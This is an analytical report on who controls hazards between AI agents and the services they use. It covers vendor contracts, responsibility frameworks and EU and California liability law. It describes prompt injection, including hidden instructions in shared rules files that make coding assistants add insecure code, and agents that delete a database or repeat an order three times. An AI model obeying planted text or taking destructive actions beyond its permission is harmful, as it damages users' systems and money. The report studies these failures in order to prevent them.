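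Google's Threat Intelligence Group found that intruders used Drift's tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. It estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The intruders also read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to the product as compromised, whichever service it gave access to.

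The damage could spread further because the copied records included support messages, into which people sometimes paste passwords and keys. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its own access tokens in the data taken from its account and replaced them. A weakness at Salesloft had exposed data in Cloudflare's Salesforce account, and that data could have exposed the systems of Cloudflare's customers, who may never have heard of Drift.

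Several parties could cancel the tokens. Each customer could disconnect Drift from its own account, but few had reason to, because a request made with a stolen token looked much like one from Drift. Salesforce could cancel every token it had issued to Drift, but not those that opened Google accounts. Salesloft was the only party connected to all the customers and services, and the tokens had been stolen from its systems. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce together cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, two days after the last data theft for which Google gave a date. Google separately cancelled the tokens for its email service.

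Salesforce said that the incident did not come from a vulnerability in its platform. This was accurate, because its servers accepted valid tokens as designed, as Railway's had. Cloudflare, however, told its customers that it was responsible for the tools it chose.

Okta, which sells login systems, avoided the theft. Someone tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account, but Okta had restricted the IP addresses from which the connection would work. This control didn't depend on Salesloft keeping the token secret, but Okta had to know which addresses Drift's legitimate requests would come from. Only the supplier can provide that information, and it belongs in a written interface agreement.

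### When every vendor calls a flaw expected behaviour

Railway and Salesforce could each truthfully say that their systems had worked as designed. Vendors sometimes give the same answer when a researcher reports a weakness before it has harmed anyone. If the weakness involves several products, each vendor may conclude that someone else is responsible for it.

The security company Pillar received this response in early 2025, when it reported a problem that affected both Cursor and GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant. Both products read *rules files*, which tell the assistant how a team wants its code written. Developers share these files publicly and copy them from one another. Pillar showed that a file could contain instructions that the model could read but a person could not see, and that the model might then add insecure code to a project without mentioning it.

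Cursor replied that the risk was the user's responsibility, and it maintained that the vulnerability was not on its side after Pillar sent more detail. GitHub replied that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting what Copilot suggests. The vendors had a reasonable case, because neither writes the rules files or decides which ones a developer should trust, and a programmer who accepts insecure code without reading it has skipped the review that both companies ask for.

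Pillar objected that these answers put a new kind of attack outside the vendors' responsibility while developers were relying more and more on the tools' output. The details of the case strengthen this objection, because a developer can check a rules file only if the screen shows what the model will read, and here it did not. Developers could still review the finished code, but they would have to find a deliberately hidden flaw with no hint that it existed. The vendors had made the party with the least information responsible for checking, as Railway had when it left customers to work out what a token could reach.

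In May 2025 GitHub began warning users when a file contains hidden text. The warning gives reviewers some of the information they lacked, and GitHub could add it without conceding that Copilot had a flaw. It appears only on GitHub's website, so a developer who copies a rules file from somewhere else may never see it.

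## Shared-responsibility frameworks and liability law for AI agents

Cursor and GitHub treated Pillar's finding as a matter for their users, which is a common response among AI vendors. In Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026), security researchers describe reporting flaws to vendors, who almost always replied that they were responsible only for the model. The vendors considered user errors, browser weaknesses and *prompt injection* (planted text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions) "out of scope". Suppliers' contracts limit their responsibility just as narrowly. Voluntary frameworks and new laws divide responsibility differently, but they rarely settle who must control a hazard that arises between two firms' products.

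### What the model providers' terms assign

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, the customer must "evaluate whether Outputs are appropriate for Customer's use case" before using them, and also decides where a person should review them. An output is anything the model generates in response to a request, including an order to a wholesaler. Agent software acts on outputs almost at once, so in practice the customer has to build the evaluation in beforehand, for example as a spending limit or an approval rule.

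Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, users decide what access and authority to give agents and are "responsible for actions they take and content they share". Users must provide oversight suited to the task, and if an agent makes purchases, they must monitor their accounts and report errors promptly. The nurse who went home after asking for vaccine would have struggled to do this. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes business customers "solely responsible" for all use of outputs.

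The contracts also settle who *indemnifies* whom, meaning who promises to cover the other's costs if a third party sues.

| Question | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether an output is fit to use? | The customer | The customer |
| What does the provider indemnify? | Claims that authorised use infringes intellectual property | Claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property |
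| Does that include claims arising from a combination with other firms' products? | No | No |
| What does the customer indemnify? | Claims about its inputs and data, or about prohibited uses | Claims about its applications and content, or about use in breach of the agreement |
| What is the usual limit on what either side owes the other? | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |

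Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to indemnify a customer whose agent deletes a database or orders the same goods three times. Anthropic also excludes compensation for lost data and lost profits, as far as the law allows. OpenAI's limit on liability does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

This division is reasonable in that the provider serves many customers and sees little of what their agents do, whereas each customer chooses its own tools and permissions. But the customer cannot change how the model responds to a timeout, and may not be told when that behaviour changes. OpenAI promises to notify customers of an update that materially reduces what its services can do. But a new model that retried failed orders more persistently might count as an improvement, so customers might not be notified and could go on using limits designed for the old one, much as Beech kept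 its 30-volt switches. OpenAI also warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, but that helps with an interface only if the documentation covers it.

The customer in these contracts is whoever holds the account, often the developer of the agent software rather than the deployer. Anthropic requires its customers to warn their own users that factual statements in outputs need checking. This is a flow-down requirement like those on Apollo, but it passes on only a general caution, not technical details such as how often the model retries.

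A contract could encourage prevention by making an indemnity conditional on safeguards. OpenAI, for example, withdraws its indemnity for outputs if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. A provider could similarly offer to cover some losses from an agent's actions, provided the deployer kept approvals switched on.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project whose contributors include Cisco, Meta, IBM and Anthropic. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) builds on the charts that cloud companies use to show customers which parts of security customers must handle themselves. It divides an AI system into five layers.

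| Layer | What it covers | Parties listed as accountable |
|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | Business rules, regulation, staff training | Deploying organisation |
| AI Information | Which data the system can use, and how | Deploying organisation and model provider |
| AI Application | The product built on the model, including an agent | Application developer and agentic provider |
| AI Platform | The services that host and run models and agents | Platform provider and model provider |
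| AI Model Provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | Model provider |

The framework also defines eight kinds of party: model providers, data providers, firms that serve models, platform providers, suppliers of agent software ("agentic providers"), application developers, governance staff and users. One company can fill several of these roles. Under CoSAI's rule, every activity within a layer should have exactly one accountable party.

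CoSAI (2026) illustrates the method with a prompt injection that makes a customer service chatbot reveal personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting it. The platform provider is responsible for the protections in its infrastructure. The application developer is responsible for the guardrails and data access controls, and the deploying organisation for the policies that defined what the chatbot could access. Each party can then start repairing its own controls without waiting for agreement on who was at fault.

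In that example, each layer has its own fault. Responsibility is harder to assign when a hazard arises between layers, and the row in CoSAI's charts most relevant to such hazards is "Integration Security". In charts of this kind, the *accountable* party answers for the result and the *responsible* party does the work. The table applies the row to the veterinary clinic's triple order.

| Party | CoSAI's assignment | Its part in the triple order |
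|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Not involved | Trained the model to retry after a timeout |
| Platform provider | Support | Ran the program |
| Agentic provider | Support | Set the software to wait 30 seconds |
| Application developer | Accountable | Connected the agent to the wholesaler |
| Deploying organisation | Responsible | Limited each order but not the total |
| Wholesaler | None | Took 40 seconds to confirm and accepted duplicates |

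This is better than having no chart, because someone is answerable for the connection. The application developer is the firm that sold the clinic its agent, or the clinic itself if it assembled the agent. Either could run a test order with a delayed reply and cap daily spending.

But the row leaves out two firms that contributed to the hazard. It lists the model provider as "not involved", although the provider's model repeated the order. The wholesaler was best placed to prevent the problem, but it does not appear because the eight parties do not include companies whose ordinary services an agent happens to use.

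The framework is also inconsistent about who is responsible for safety in the agent software. It describes agentic providers as having "primary responsibility" for safety controls around tool execution, with application developers in a supporting role. But its chart for application safety systems makes the developer accountable and gives the agentic provider the supporting role. A limit on retries fits both descriptions, so each firm could cite the framework to argue that the other is responsible for it.

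Accountability also depends on the agent's autonomy, which CoSAI grades from 0 to 5. At levels 0 and 1, where a person starts every action, the user or deploying organisation is accountable. At levels 2 and 3, where a person approves plans or supervises, the application developer is accountable. At levels 4 and 5, where people handle only exceptions or review the work afterwards, the developer and the agentic provider share accountability, so the rule of one accountable party no longer holds. The clinic's agent could place orders below £2,000 without approval, which puts it at about level 4.

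The practical advice is stronger. Governance staff should keep a register of risks with an owner and a deadline for each, which is more than the minimum hazard log in MIL-STD-882E requires. Organisations with agents at levels 4 and 5 should test their emergency stop every month or after each deployment, and write the division of responsibility into their suppliers' contracts. A large bank might be able to negotiate such terms, but a clinic that accepts standard terms online has little chance of changing them. CoSAI leaves liability and penalties to contracts and the law, so Anthropic can contribute to a framework that makes model providers accountable for prompt injection while supplying its own models "as is".

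The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) refers to a set of 247 control objectives divided among five supply-chain roles. Other frameworks divide responsibility differently, so two firms that each follow a published framework could still disagree about which role each of them has.

### The Gradient Institute's three tiers

Reid and colleagues, of Australia's Gradient Institute, start from the relationship between organisations rather than the parts of one system. Their August 2026 report covers failures that arise when AI agents interact and identifies who can act at each of its three tiers of shared governance.

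| Tier | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | An IT help desk whose agents sort and resolve staff requests | The deploying organisation |
| Federated governance: several organisations follow agreed rules | A buyer's agent negotiating with a supplier's agent under a standing agreement | Each organisation for its own agents; the parties to the agreement, or the operator of a shared platform, for what passes between them |
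| Open environments: no central authority | Agents that deal with strangers' agents on the public internet | Each organisation for its own agents; otherwise only collective action, such as voluntary standards |

Part of the federated example already exists. Walmart uses agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, though people still represent the suppliers.

A deployer can change tiers without noticing. For example, a company may build a customer service agent to talk to people and govern it alone, but a customer may then use their own agent to ask the questions. The company's agent is then interacting with an agent the company does not control.

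The failure closest to an interface hazard is what Reid and colleagues call miscommunication at handoffs between organisations. The receiving agent interprets a message differently from the sending agent, and both carry on as if they agreed. A standard message format does not prevent this, because both sides may use a field called "deadline" while one means the day goods leave the warehouse and the other means the day they arrive. In the Mars Climate Orbiter failure, the software departed from a specification that defined the units, whereas here both agents could comply fully with the format and still misunderstand each other.

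The deploying organisation can reduce the risk by having its agent send structured messages and ask for missing details. In their agreement, the organisations can define terms such as "place order" and "authorise payment", require joint tests and state whose interpretation prevails in a dispute. The operator of the shared system can reject messages in the wrong format and host the joint tests. Together, these measures cover much of what an interface control document contains, and each is assigned to a party able to provide it.

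Reid and colleagues compare federated governance to international aviation, where a flight from Sydney to Singapore is routine because both countries follow the same framework. The comparison is fair, but the Washington collision shows that organisations can share rules and still lack an effective integrator.

Open environments offer less protection. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that found 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours. An organisation whose agent obeyed one might notice only an odd request to an outside service. It could restrict its own agent but would have no authority over the other organisations through which the instructions were spreading.

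The study neglects the agent stack. In a footnote, Reid and colleagues treat a deployer and its AI vendor as "jointly deploying one agent", which places them in the singular tier. They assign all of that tier's controls to the deployer, while noting that the deployer may not implement each one itself. PocketOS would belong in this tier, although it could not add a delay to Railway's deletion command. The omission is understandable in a study of how agents affect each other, but many of today's hazards arise between an agent and an ordinary service.

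The Gradient Institute study also identifies who can act without requiring anyone to do so. It leaves the choice of controls to deployers and makes no policy recommendations. CoSAI goes further by naming an accountable party, but neither can close an ownership gap unless some party accepts the duty. A firm that has never read CoSAI's chart has not accepted the duty, and one that has read it may have signed contracts that assign the duty elsewhere. For the clinic's timeout, CoSAI identifies a likely owner and Reid and colleagues provide the terms that the firms would need to agree, but the firms would still have to combine the two in a contract.

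### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

Unlike these frameworks, the EU's AI Act can require firms to cooperate. It divides most duties between the *provider*, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit.

Under Article 25, another firm becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A deployer can therefore become the legal provider as easily as it becomes the integrator. For example, a recruitment agency that used a general-purpose agent to rank applicants would take on the provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation. The original provider would have to give the agency information and technical access unless it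 had clearly ruled out high-risk use, which it could do with a sentence in its terms.

The article also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each firm that supplies tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. It resembles an interface control document, but its purpose is legal compliance, so the firms could meet the requirement without discussing timeouts. Each agreement binds a supplier to the provider but not to the other suppliers. Free and open-source tools are exempt, and many of the connectors that agents use are open source.

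Srinivasan, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, also points out that when an agent chooses another company's tool or agent while it is working, the deployer may not know which firms took part. A written agreement works only between firms that knew about each other beforehand.

Most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A firm relying on Article 25 should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to its system.

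### The EU Product Liability Directive

Under the new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, claimants seeking compensation must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but they do not have to prove negligence. The directive expressly includes software, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive whose coverage of software was disputed.

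A component maker is liable along with the manufacturer if its defective component made the whole product defective. A component can be a digital service that the product needs in order to work, which could include access to a model. The component maker has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the whole product or in the manufacturer's instructions. When several firms are liable, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them, and that firm can then pursue the others. A contract cannot remove the injured person's rights.

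A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products likely to be connected to it. Agent software with a 30-second timeout might therefore be defective because shops can be expected to take longer to reply, even though the software works as its developer specified. This provision addresses an interface hazard more directly than CoSAI's chart does.

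The other provision limits component makers' liability to parts that the manufacturer integrated or agreed to. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer does not agree to a connection merely by making it technically possible. A developer that supports an open standard such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) would therefore probably not be liable for every tool that a user connects through it.

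Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, and data used for professional purposes even if the owner also uses the data privately. It would not cover the clinic's vaccine or PocketOS's booking records. Businesses have to rely on their contracts and on national law. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue for harm caused by negligent use of AI.

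### California's AB 316

Under AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or present evidence that someone else was at fault.

Air Canada had made a similar argument in an earlier Canadian case. According to CoSAI, the airline claimed that its chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about fares, was a separate entity. The airline lost and had to pay the passenger $812.02.

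That case involved only one company. Srinivasan argues that AB 316 works less well when several firms' systems interact, because it does not establish which of them should pay. Each firm can accept that AI autonomy is no excuse and still blame the others.

### One deletion under three laws

A variation on the PocketOS incident shows which questions each law would settle. Suppose that in 2027 a woman in Lyon asks an agent to tidy her personal website. One company supplies the model, a Californian company sells her the agent software, and a third, which she chose herself, hosts the site. The agent finds a token with too much access and uses it to delete the only copy of her family photographs.

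| Law | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 25 | Nothing, because tidying a website is not a high-risk use | Whether the three firms need any agreement with each other |
| Product Liability Directive | She can claim for her photographs without proving negligence, whatever the firms' terms exclude | Whose product was defective, and whether the host counts as a component maker |
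| AB 316, if she sues in California | No firm can argue that the agent acted autonomously | How to divide the fault between them |

She might well win compensation, but none of these laws would have required the host to delay deletions, a measure Railway adopted a week after the PocketOS loss.

### Whether liability closes ownership gaps

The economic argument for using liability to close such gaps is that a firm that expects to pay for a loss has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention costs less. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi therefore argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. In the PocketOS case, that was Railway. A host that expected to compensate customers for lost data would have had a strong incentive to add a delay to API deletions before anyone lost a database.

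Unlike a checklist, liability also gives firms a reason to look for hazards that no regulator has thought of. Joint liability under the EU directive strengthens this incentive. A developer that may have to pay for the whole loss, and then recover a share from its suppliers, has good reason to ask them how their products behave and to get the answers in writing.

However, the incentive only works if the firm has a realistic chance of having to pay. Contracts between businesses can cap liability at a year's fees, and a loss as small as the clinic's £3,000 may not justify a lawsuit. If 5,000 clinics each absorb such a loss, the firm that could prevent all of these losses may never face a claim. Railway repaired its API after bad publicity, well before any court could have ruled.

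Proving a claim is also difficult when the evidence is split among firms. At the clinic, the wholesaler's records would show three valid orders, the model provider's would show three reasonable requests, and the agent software's would show two timeouts and a success. Only someone with all three records could see the cause. Reid and colleagues describe three obstacles to tracing a failure. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to pick out of a full record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. Better logs help with the first two problems but not the last. The EU directive gives individual claimants some help by letting courts order a firm to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses, but those rules do not help a clinic suing a supplier.

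A further objection is that liability may fall on a party that could not have controlled the hazard. Standard terms make this likely because they pass responsibility to customers, who cannot alter the model or software they are given. The risk of lawsuits may also make firms more reluctant to share details of near misses. Reid and colleagues say such details are already scarce because companies fear for their reputations.

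Srinivasan proposes three legal changes that would meet some of these objections. Firms would have to record what passes between agents at every handoff, and each agent would carry a verifiable identity linking it to its developer. Legislators would also set rules for dividing liability, possibly including a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible. That developer could rebut the presumption with evidence against another firm.

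The presumption is the most promising of these for closing ownership gaps, because one firm would know before any accident that it is likely to pay. That firm would then have a reason to act as integrator. It could limit retries, test the effect of slow replies and refuse to connect to services that accept duplicate orders, although it could not rewrite a wholesaler's ordering service. The logs would mainly help to explain an accident afterwards, unless someone had the job of reading them for near misses.

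## How the cases compare, and where aerospace practice does not fit AI agents

A firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to act as integrator, but it still has to know what to check. It can get some guidance from the aerospace accidents and the agent incidents, because the same few mistakes recur across them.

| Case | What did a party assume? | Who could have checked? | Who owned the hazard? | What changed? |
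|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter | The thruster file was in newton-seconds | The contractor or JPL | JPL owned part of the checking, but had no staff for it | Navigators corrected the software for the next mission |
| Apollo 13 | The heater switches would open at 80°F | NASA or either contractor | Nobody had to confirm that the new voltage had reached the switches | NASA modified the oxygen system |
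| Nimrod XV230 | Another organisation had examined the hazards properly | Anyone who inspected the dry bay | The project team, on paper | Britain created a separate regulator and duty holders |
| Washington collision | Helicopters below 200 feet were clear of airliners | The FAA and the Army, by comparing figures | The FAA, in part | The FAA removed the route |
| Irregular's tests | The test machines had no internet access | Irregular or Anthropic | Unclear | Irregular cut off access, and Anthropic asked for checks before every test |
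| PocketOS | A token for web domains could not delete a database | PocketOS or Railway | Nobody had clearly accepted it | Railway delayed deletions |
| Drift | Salesloft kept customers' tokens safe | Salesloft | Salesloft for the tokens, each customer for its records | Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens |
| Hidden text in rules files | Users would spot bad instructions or code | Cursor or GitHub | Each vendor said the user | GitHub added a warning |

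In most of these cases, a simple check would have exposed the hazard, such as warming a switch, loading a web page or subtracting the altimeter error from the gap between two flight paths. The parties had the skill to do these checks, but none of them was responsible for doing so.

### Four types of failure

| Type of failure | Cases | Practice that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody verified an assumption | Mars Climate Orbiter, Irregular's tests, PocketOS, Drift | An interface control document, with a verification matrix that names who tests each side |
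| A change did not reach everyone it affected | Apollo 13 | Change control, with each supplier confirming in writing which parts the change affects |
| Each party thought another had checked | Nimrod, rules files | A hazard log with a named owner for each hazard, and a duty holder who can stop the activity |
| Nobody analysed the combination | Washington collision | A system-of-systems hazard analysis, led by an integrator |

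The sorting is rough because some cases fit more than one group. The Mars navigators also missed a change, when engineers dropped the daily flip, and the Nimrod fire also came from a combination. One practice rarely makes up for the lack of another. A verification matrix alone would not have saved Apollo 13's oxygen tank, because the switches met the specification their maker had.

The cases are also a biased sample, because accident reports reveal more about how these practices fail than about how often they work. Even if the practices work in aerospace, AI agents differ from aerospace systems in ways that could make them fail.

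### Behaviour that nobody can fully specify

An engineer can write down what a heater switch should do at 80°F and then test it, but a language model may act differently each time it gets the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two sets, one of simulated customer service and one of general research. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

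Consistency was low for every model, including those released in 2026. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. Most models performed well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. In US aviation, by contrast, regulators require flight-critical software to behave deterministically.

More testing cannot close this gap. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent with *k* tools and *n* steps has up to *kⁿ* possible tool sequences. With 20 tools and ten steps, that is about 10 trillion.

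Nobody can specify what an agent will do, so the best reply is to specify what it is permitted to do. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) proposes fixing the operations, information sources, effects and budget of each *sub-agent*, a helper that handles part of a task, before it starts. If the task needs anything else, the system must create another sub-agent with its own limits. At the veterinary clinic, a £2,000 daily cap enforced by the agent software would have blocked the second order whatever the model did.

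The proposal acknowledges that such limits do not make the agent's actions correct. The same cap would allow a £1,500 order for the wrong vaccine. Permissions therefore suit hazards that depend on the size or kind of an action, but a person still has to check for hazards that depend on its meaning.

### Effects that blend across the supply chain

Neumann and Singh borrow a metaphor from other researchers, comparing AI supply chains to a blended soup, from which a cook can't remove one ingredient as they could from a salad. In their account, AI components influence one another through loops, conditional steps and repeated calls, so a bad result may come from the combination rather than any single component.

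In an agent, much of the blending happens in the *context*, the text the model reads before each step. Agent software often adds each tool's output to the context, and *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that one output can then influence all later reasoning. A sentence on a web page the agent read at step 3 might alter a payment at step 30, and testing the payment tool alone would not reveal this.

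*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) instead describes AI systems as increasingly modular, and warns that each firm may take responsibility only for the components it directly controls. The two descriptions are compatible, because effects can spread across components even when each component has a clear owner. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that the organisation using an AI system may not know about a risk because a supplier kept it confidential, because the supplier never noticed it, or because it appears only when several suppliers' technologies interact. The paper suggests allocating legal responsibility according to what each firm contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

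Aerospace has blended effects too, such as the Black Hawk's altimeter error. But that error was stable enough to measure and correct, and nobody can do the same for the effect of an arbitrary web page on a model.

Although finding the cause of a hazard matters for repairs, a firm can often control the hazard without doing so, as Railway did by delaying deletions. This favours placing controls where an action takes effect. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use* proposes choosing those controls with System-Theoretic Process Analysis and then having software enforce rules about where information can flow.

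### Tools chosen during the task

An aerospace manufacturer knows its suppliers before it builds anything, whereas an agent may search for a service mid-task and connect to one its deployer has never heard of. Nannini and colleagues point out that this rules out the supplier agreements required by Article 25 of the EU AI Act, and that the safety assessment made before sale may describe a set of tools the agent no longer uses.

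The tool's owner may be equally unaware of the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 products, found that only seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as ordinary browsers. Okta defended itself against the Drift thieves by accepting connections only from known addresses, a method that would be hard to apply to such agents.

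A deployer can respond by letting the agent choose only among tools that the organisation has already admitted. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) describes software that applies seven conditions to each request:

- the organisation has approved the supplier
- the contract is active
- the tool's version conforms to the agreed interface
- the supplier may handle that class of data
- the data stays in a permitted location
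- the supplier may perform that class of action
- the service is working

A supplier that fails any condition is ineligible, however cheap or fast it is. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes a similar step for newly discovered tools, which would receive a defined scope, checks and logging rules before first use. A trial order with a delayed reply could have tested the clinic's wholesaler at that stage.

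This works well for a business with a few dozen regular suppliers, but badly for an agent meant to shop across the whole internet, since nobody can sign an agreement with every shop. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) suggests shipping as a model, where vessels that have no contract with each other follow common navigation rules and broadcast their identity and course. Agents have no equivalent yet. Until they do, a deployer could let its agent read unfamiliar sites, but allow it to pay or send private data only if the supplier is admitted or a person approves. Reading still carries some risk, because a page can contain a prompt injection.

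### Changes that nobody announces

The Apollo contractors lost track of one voltage change in 1965, whereas an agent's owner may face changes every week. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the public registry of Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, the programs through which firms offer tools to agents. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so silently, keeping the same identifiers. Some of these changes were only rewritten descriptions, but 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. The registry also does not record tool definitions, so it cannot show when a tool starts doing something different.

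A small software change can reverse the effect of a command. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, studied the tool that lets agents create code repositories on GitHub. If a request gives only a name, version 1.4 creates a private repository and version 1.3 a public one. A model given the instructions for 1.4 can correctly leave out the privacy setting when creating a private repository. If the request then reaches a machine still running 1.3, that version also accepts it as valid, and the code becomes public.

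Models also change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 model services over more than four months, which detected 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek kept one model name through ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the nine developers in that study gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one described in its safety tests.

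The usual remedy is *pinning*, or insisting on one exact version. Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so a customer can detect any change. Abraham and Bucknall would also require providers to disclose changes to the parts around a model, such as its filters and standing instructions.

Pinning a tool's version can block harmless requests and miss changes in the tool's behaviour. Kim and Kang tested six requests that were waiting while the GitHub tool changed version. Strict pinning stopped all six, although three were harmless. Their method, which compares what a request would do under each version, blocked only the other three, but someone must first analyse the tool's source code. *ProbeID* (2026) tracked how far tools drifted from their original behaviour. One tool's drift score rose from 0.10 after a day to the maximum of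 1.00 after 55 days, while its pinned version showed no change.

Two easier measures partly close the gap. An agent can state every important setting in its requests. Kim and Kang found that a request explicitly marked private stayed private under both versions. A deployer can repeat its acceptance tests on a schedule as well as after announced updates.

### No prime contractor

Most of the aerospace practices rely on a party that can give orders to every supplier. Few agent deployments have one. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, most agents depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. When a business builds an agent on a platform such as HubSpot's, the platform provider cannot foresee every use, the business cannot inspect the model, and neither fully controls what the other contributes.

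A deployer without authority over its suppliers can still choose among them. Nine of the 30 products let customers select models from different providers, so a dissatisfied customer can switch model providers. A deployer can also buy from a company that controls more of the system. OpenAI controls both the model and the software in ChatGPT Agent, which removes one boundary between firms. Large customers can set conditions, as Anthropic did for its testing partners.

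These are weaker than a prime contractor's powers, and a clinic has almost none of them. The company that sells a finished agent is the most plausible substitute for a prime contractor, because it selects the parts and deals with many customers, but it cannot order a model provider to change anything. This difference from aerospace is the hardest to address, and it makes controls that a firm can apply on its own side of an interface more valuable.

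### Whether the cost is justified

Formal safety work takes time and money, as the weekly Orion meetings and the £400,000 Nimrod safety case show. Most agent tasks do not warrant anything similar. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its study were irreversible.

That percentage still amounts to about 8,000 calls in a sample of nearly a million, and a provider may miss some harmful ones, such as the clinic's repeated orders. People also supervise complex tasks less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in the same study, 87% of calls for simple tasks had some human oversight, compared with 67% for complex ones.

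The cost objection holds against applying the full process everywhere, which the US military's configuration handbook does not recommend either. It is much weaker against individual checks, since loading a web page from a test machine takes a minute. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the demands on an agent should rise with its autonomy, because one that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it runs unattended. A reasonable scale for these demands would combine autonomy, the difficulty of undoing a mistake and the number of people affected.

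| Deployment | Proportionate control |
|---|---|
| Drafts or searches, and a person reviews the result before it has any effect | Restricted access to data and tools |
| Changes the organisation's own records, which staff can easily restore | The same, plus pinned versions, a separate backup and scheduled tests |
| Spends money, deletes data or contacts outsiders without review | A short written interface agreement, a hazard log with named owners and tests of slow or failed replies |
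| Could injure people, or repeats one arrangement across thousands of customers | The same, plus a hazard analysis of the whole system, an independent check and formal risk acceptance |

The clinic's agent belongs at least in the third row, but a clinic could not afford to negotiate with each supplier over £3,000 of vaccine. The company that sells the agent could instead make one agreement with the wholesaler and spread the cost across all its clinic customers.

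## A worked interface agreement and hazard log for an agent deployment

A technical standard already governs part of the connection between a company that sells an agent and a wholesaler that takes the agent's orders, so the two companies do not have to write their agreement from scratch. For software tools this standard is usually the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and Anthropic is testing a similar one for laboratory and factory equipment. Both leave out much of what an interface control document (ICD) would contain, including what each side should do when a command gets no reply.

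### What the Model Context Protocol leaves open

Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool provider gives each tool a name, a plain-language description and an exact format for its inputs. A tool can use the format to reject a date written in the wrong format, but the format does not establish what the date refers to or whether a quantity of 12 means 12 bottles or 12 cases. The provider can explain these details in the description, but may not think to include them.

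The provider can also attach four labels that describe how the tool behaves. One indicates whether the tool is *idempotent*, meaning that repeating the same call has no further effect.

| Label | Meaning | Assumed if the provider omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite something | Yes |
| Idempotent | The agent software can safely repeat a call | No |
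| Open-world | The tool deals with outside parties or content | Yes |

These defaults are cautious. Agent software that followed them strictly would not repeat a call to an unlabelled ordering tool on its own. But the labels are only hints. In a March blog post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project acknowledged that many providers omit them and that agent software varies in how strictly it follows the defaults. At that time, no agent software showed the labels to the person approving an action. A tool that its provider labels read-only can still delete files, so the project advises companies that need a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox.

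A provider can also mislead without meaning to. In slides for a 2026 developers' summit on the protocol, Munjal describes a tool called "ensure_user", whose name suggests that it only checks that an account exists. The tool also replaced the account's access key on every call, so three retries locked out three connected systems.

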